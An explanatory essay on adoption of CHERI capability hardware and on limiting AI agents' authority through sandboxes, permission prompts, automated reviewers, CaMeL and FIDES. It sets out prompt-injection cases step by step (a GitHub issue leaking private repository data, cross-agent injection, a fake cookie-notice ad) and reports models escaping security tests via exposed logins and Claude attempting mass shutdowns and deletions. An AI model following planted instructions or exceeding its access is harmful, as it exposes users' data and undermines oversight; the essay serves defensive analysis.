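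The first commercial CHERI chips are microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and industrial equipment. They use CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft designed for devices with little memory. It has built-in support for compartments and protects freed memory. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (November 2025) announced the first stable version. At the time, the British company SCI Semiconductor was waiting for its first ICENI chips from the factory.

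SCI's founders include David Chisnall, who had studied why C programs fail on capability hardware. By September 2026 the company had raised another £5 million and had more than £2 million in orders, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). SCI described demand as "overwhelming", but its government contracts were worth £7.7 million, nearly four times as much as its orders. Its chief executive said customers were taking memory safety more seriously because of the number of flaws AI was finding. New EU reporting rules for products with digital components also took effect that month.

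Microcontrollers suit CHERI for much the same reason that telephone exchanges suited System 250. The manufacturer usually supplies all of a device's software and can recompile it without waiting for outside developers.

Arm helped develop CHERI but had not turned Morello, a research chip, into a product. In November 2026, *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) still named Morello and CHERIoT as the two most prominent versions of CHERI. Two Arm engineers helped write *CHERI Roadmap for Linux*, so the company had not abandoned the idea. UKRI (2025), the UK's research funding agency, says that CHERI has also been evaluated for Intel and AMD processors, though an evaluation does not commit anyone to building it.

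Software is further along than hardware. The alliance's page on *User space support* counts 10,000 open-source packages converted for CheriBSD. Linux needs more work, including changes to the basic C library that most of its programs use.

### Public money and weak demand

The UK government has paid for much of this progress. In a 2025 notice on its procurement site, Find a Tender, it described CHERI as commercially viable but said private companies were investing too little in memory safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then hired the consultancy PA to run a deployment program. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) lists the program's aims, including combining demand from several industries and showing CHERI's value in real use. At the same 2026 conference, the department's Bradley Finn asked CHERI's developers for "clear evidence-based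 adoption stories".

Faily attributed the weak demand to a deadlock. Software companies want to know that moving to CHERI will pay, and chip makers want to know that they will have customers. Neither can easily get this evidence until the other has invested. The alliance's list of barriers shows the same problem. It includes limited commercial demand and a shortage of production chips, trained programmers and compatible tools.

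Compatibility with old programs has not been enough to create a market for CHERI. Customers can run existing software on a CHERI processor, but to get most of the benefit they have to recompile it and sometimes change it. Chip makers have to accept larger pointers and redesign parts of processors that already sell well.

### Memory tagging and Rust

Chip makers can offer some of the same protection with less disruption through memory tagging. Arm introduced its Memory Tagging Extension in version 8.5 of its architecture. The processor stores a four-bit number with every 16 bytes of memory and puts a matching number in the unused top bits of each pointer. If a program uses a pointer whose number does not match the memory's, the processor reports an error.

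Unlike CHERI's tags, these do not mark genuine capabilities, and a program can change the number in a pointer with ordinary arithmetic. Four bits allow only 16 values, so if the system chooses them at random, a wrong pointer has a one in 16 chance of matching. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) stresses that CHERI does not rely on chance or on keeping secrets from the attacker.

Unlike CHERI, memory tagging leaves pointers the same size, and most programs can use it without source code changes. Google offered it as an option on the Pixel 8 in 2023, and Apple built a stronger form into the iPhone 17 in 2025. Memory tagging therefore reached ordinary customers while CHERI was still mainly in laboratories. However, memory tagging does not provide compartments or limit what a program can do with a valid pointer.

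The programming language Rust prevents most memory errors without special hardware. Its compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and the compiled program checks for most of the others as it runs. Moore, one of CHERI's designers, agreed that Rust was "great for new code" but thought it impractical to rewrite the vast amount of existing C and C++. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024) likewise argued that CHERI might be the fastest way to make memory safety widespread.

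Google's experience with Android weakens this argument. The company reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent, after it began writing most new code in Rust and other safe languages while leaving most of the old code alone. Flaws tend to be in recently written code, because people have already found and fixed many of the older ones. A company that can switch languages for new work may therefore get much of the benefit without new processors.

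That option is less useful to the defence suppliers in Faily's study, whose products often stay in service for decades and run on small processors. Several teams nevertheless saw Rust as a competitor to CHERI. The two can also work together, because CHERI can still enforce bounds in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers turn off some of its checks.

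## Whether limits on AI agents' authority will be adopted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and other software carries them out. Coding agents usually run under their user's account, and browser agents can act on sites where the user has already logged in. Like most programs on Unix and Windows, they have ambient authority. An attacker usually has to find a flaw in an ordinary program's code to misuse it, but may be able to misuse an agent just by writing something it will read.

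This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes one that researchers demonstrated on coding agents connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in public and private repositories:

1. The attacker posts a report in a company's public repository. The text asks for information from a private repository to be added as a comment.
2. An employee's agent reads the report. It has the employee's access to both repositories.
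3. The agent follows the planted request and fetches the private information.
4. It posts the information as a public comment, where the attacker can read it.

The agent is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. GitHub's permission check passes because the employee is allowed to read the private repository. CHERI would not help, since the attack involves no memory error.

According to O'Reilly's *Beyond prompt injection*, attacks of this kind on production systems began in late 2025. It also cites academic research in which a single poisoned email led a model to reveal login keys for other computers in up to 80 percent of trials.

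### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Vendors have mainly restrained agents with permission prompts, which let the user approve or reject an action, and sandboxes, which use the operating system to restrict what the agents' commands can access.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs commands by default in a sandbox that blocks network access and lets them change files only in the user's current workspace. Codex has to ask before going beyond these limits. Users can allow particular internet sites, or remove the sandbox with a setting called `danger-full-access`.

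Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It also offers a sandbox, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new thing they want the agent to do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

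Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6 percent of the testers refused. They refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product.

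Real users were not very careful either. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among Codex users inside OpenAI.

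OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by having a model review actions in place of the user. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven, and Codex has to stop and ask the user about only three. Anthropic made a similar reviewer the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the study.

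These reviewers seem to be better guards than tired users, but they do not reduce the authority the agent could misuse if a reviewer makes a mistake. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead their reviewers, and did not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

Least authority is also harder to arrange for an agent than for a text editor, whose user picks each file in an "Open" dialog. An agent's user only states a goal, and the agent works out which files and accounts it needs.

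### Sending Bob a document with CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". CaMeL works out the agent's steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models: a planning model that decides which tools to use and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

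Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example from the paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. With a policy that protects private documents, CaMeL could handle the request like this:

1. The planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
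2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and attaches a tag that marks them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address. The interpreter tags both as untrusted, because they came from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document. Its tag lists the people who may read it, in this case the user and Bob.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool, which requires the recipient to be on the document's list of readers. Bob is on it, so the email goes out.

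If an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step for that. A cleverer attacker might replace Bob's address with another one. Willison's original design would have sent the document there, because the plan had not changed. CaMeL's check in step 5 stops the email or prompts the user to approve it.

Under the policy, an attacker could still cause Bob to receive the wrong file by changing the document's name to that of another file Bob was allowed to read.

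CaMeL's capabilities, unlike Dennis and Van Horn's, do not authorize a program to do anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such designs, quotes CaMeL's definition of them as "tags assigned to each individual value". According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds checks on a plan before it runs, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. This makes them closer to the security labels that the Orange Book required. CaMeL comes closest to least authority in giving its quarantined model no tools.

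Someone also has to write and update the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this burden and warned that users who have to approve too many exceptions may stop paying attention, which was also a problem with Claude Code's prompts.

### Fewer attacks, fewer finished tasks

Researchers often test these defences with AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used a version that divides each job among several agents. One of the team, Ilia Shumailov, had also helped design CaMeL. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each model:

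| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on every agent |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL ran without any policies, so the improvement came from separating planning from untrusted data. The results do not show how much the tags add.

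The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the team asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent got the applicants' records from a database agent, and they contained a planted instruction. CaMeL kept the instruction away from both agents' planning models. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. After the team made agents send instructions and data separately, much as System 250 kept capabilities and data in separate segments, no attack succeeded.

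CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On another benchmark, made up of industrial tasks, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The benchmarks did not describe each tool's output, so the researchers had to add descriptions.

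*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a larger loss after adapting CaMeL's published code and running it on the original AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers had an interest in the comparison, and their adaptation may not have got the best results from CaMeL. Still, a customer who had to adapt CaMeL to existing tools might have similar trouble.

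Some tasks don't suit CaMeL at all. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, the planning model cannot write the steps without reading the email.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are also difficult to restrict, because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model prepared in advance for many possible screens. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were alternatives that never ran. The agents kept up to 57 percent of leading models' unrestricted performance. An attacker could still fool them with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, because the plan included a step for closing such notices. The agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

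### What Microsoft and Google have released

Microsoft has released FIDES, a system that resembles CaMeL but lets the planning model choose one action at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it. Anything the agent produces gets the strictest combination of the labels on the data it has read.

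These labels can prevent accidents as well as attacks. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. His inbox contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both messages, only Alex is allowed to see everything it has read, so it must ask him before replying to Marco.

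Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers have to turn it on. GitHub's command-line agent also supports it, but only for some tools and only if users enable a hidden option.

Google has borrowed from CaMeL for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that approves or rejects each action without seeing the text of web pages. Chrome is also meant to limit the agent to sites relevant to the task, with one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. This is close to least authority, although a model decides which sites are relevant. Google began with a simpler version with only the second list, because it could not yet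 tell how much the restrictions would hinder users.

Researchers are still extending the approach. For example, *SPA* (2026) keeps labels on data that an agent saves from one request and uses in a later one.

### Reasons to expect a repeat

The demand for compatibility that helped Unix and Windows also affects agents. People want agents to work with the email accounts, websites and programs they already use, nearly all of which rely on ambient authority. FIDES treats the output of unlabeled tools as trusted and public, so old tools keep working, but any instructions an attacker plants in their output are also treated as trusted. CHERI makes a similar compromise when it runs old code with access to all of a program's memory.

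Users have also given up protection for convenience. Claude Code and Codex started with fairly strict defaults, but many users turned those defaults off or wrote rules that made them nearly useless. Stricter limits might only lead more people to do the same.

The people who would have to do the work often wouldn't benefit from it. To connect a new set of tools to Microsoft's system with detailed labels, someone has to describe each tool's output, write code that passes its labels on and choose a policy for it. The author of a calendar tool gains little from this. In Microsoft's email example, even the user, Alex, may not gain much, since he wants to clear his inbox and it is his employer that wants the sales figures kept secret.

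Models are also getting better at resisting attacks without limits on their authority, which could reduce demand for such limits, much as Rust has reduced the need for CHERI. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attackers tried each of 72 scenarios ten times and never succeeded against three Claude models running with the automatic reviewer. Buyers who see such results may not want to give up a tenth or more of an agent's usefulness for a firmer guarantee.

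But these tests used attacks prepared in advance, and a determined attacker can keep adjusting the attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a larger exercise in which attackers adapted and had some success against every leading model. Willison thinks that even a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks is inadequate, because attackers will look for the 1 percent that succeed.

### Reasons agents may turn out differently

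Agents do not yet have decades of software built around them. The AI Agent Index found that 24 of the 30 agents it surveyed were released or received major new features in 2024 or 2025. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that already has space for extra information about each request. Microsoft puts its labels there, and programs that don't understand them can ignore them. Capability hardware caused much more trouble for C programs because it changed the size of their pointers.

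A few companies can also change how large numbers of agents behave. Anthropic switched most customers to its automatic reviewer by changing a default. Companies that use Codex can prevent employees from turning off the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a configuration for this. Google had similar control over its Nest Hub displays when it replaced their operating system with Fuchsia. But control does not give a vendor a reason to restrict its agents. Anthropic changed its default largely to spare users from interruptions, and a company whose agent refuses too many tasks may lose customers to a rival.

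AI may also make old software easier to convert. Much of the work that CaMeL and FIDES require, such as describing a tool's output, is routine programming that a coding agent could do. There is some evidence that AI already helps programmers change old code faster. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that major companies were fixing hundreds in a single update.

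Converting a program to use less authority is harder than patching it, because someone must decide what each part should be allowed to do, while a patch usually leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Capsicum's developers thought that dividing programs into parts was the largest problem with their approach.

Rising attacks could make customers willing to accept more restrictions. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no total (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

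The NCSC said that attackers were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses, and it advised getting basic security right. Organizations may therefore spend their money on faster patching rather than on limiting agents' authority. Such limits would still reduce the damage from unpatched flaws.

During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A model cannot reuse a password it has no way to read, or reach an outside system without network access.

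Businesses may also want firmer guarantees before they rely on agents. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) cites lack of confidence in security as a main reason that many AI pilot projects never reach production, though Red Hat has an interest in the claim because it sells software to such businesses. If the claim is right, the best early market may be companies that run agents on their own tools, because they can write their own labels and policies and get the benefit themselves. System 250 and the first CHERI microcontrollers found customers in similar conditions.

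### Harm through permitted access

Even widely adopted limits would still allow some kinds of harm, partly because a limit can be too coarse. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent that handled gym reservations. The agent was restricted to part of the booking service but not to particular members' reservations. A capability for one member's reservation would have been a tighter limit.

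CoSAI proposes tying each action to a particular person, resource and set of conditions. When one agent passes work to another, the second should never have more authority than the first. CHERI enforces a similar rule for memory. The proposal from CoSAI is industry guidance, not law.

More precise limits do not help when the agent needs a dangerous power to do its job. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down programs across about two thousand groups of running software, and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. The automatic reviewer stopped it. An agent that manages such programs needs permission to stop them, and a capability granting that permission would allow disastrous shutdowns as well as sensible ones. A reviewer that checks each action might catch the disastrous ones, so vendors have reason to keep using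 reviewers even if they adopt stricter limits.

An agent can also do harm without taking any forbidden action. If an attacker plants false information in a report, CaMeL's quarantined model may repeat it in a summary, and the user may make a bad decision because of it. A model deliberately working against its user could also put false information in a summary, or write subtly faulty code in files it had permission to edit.
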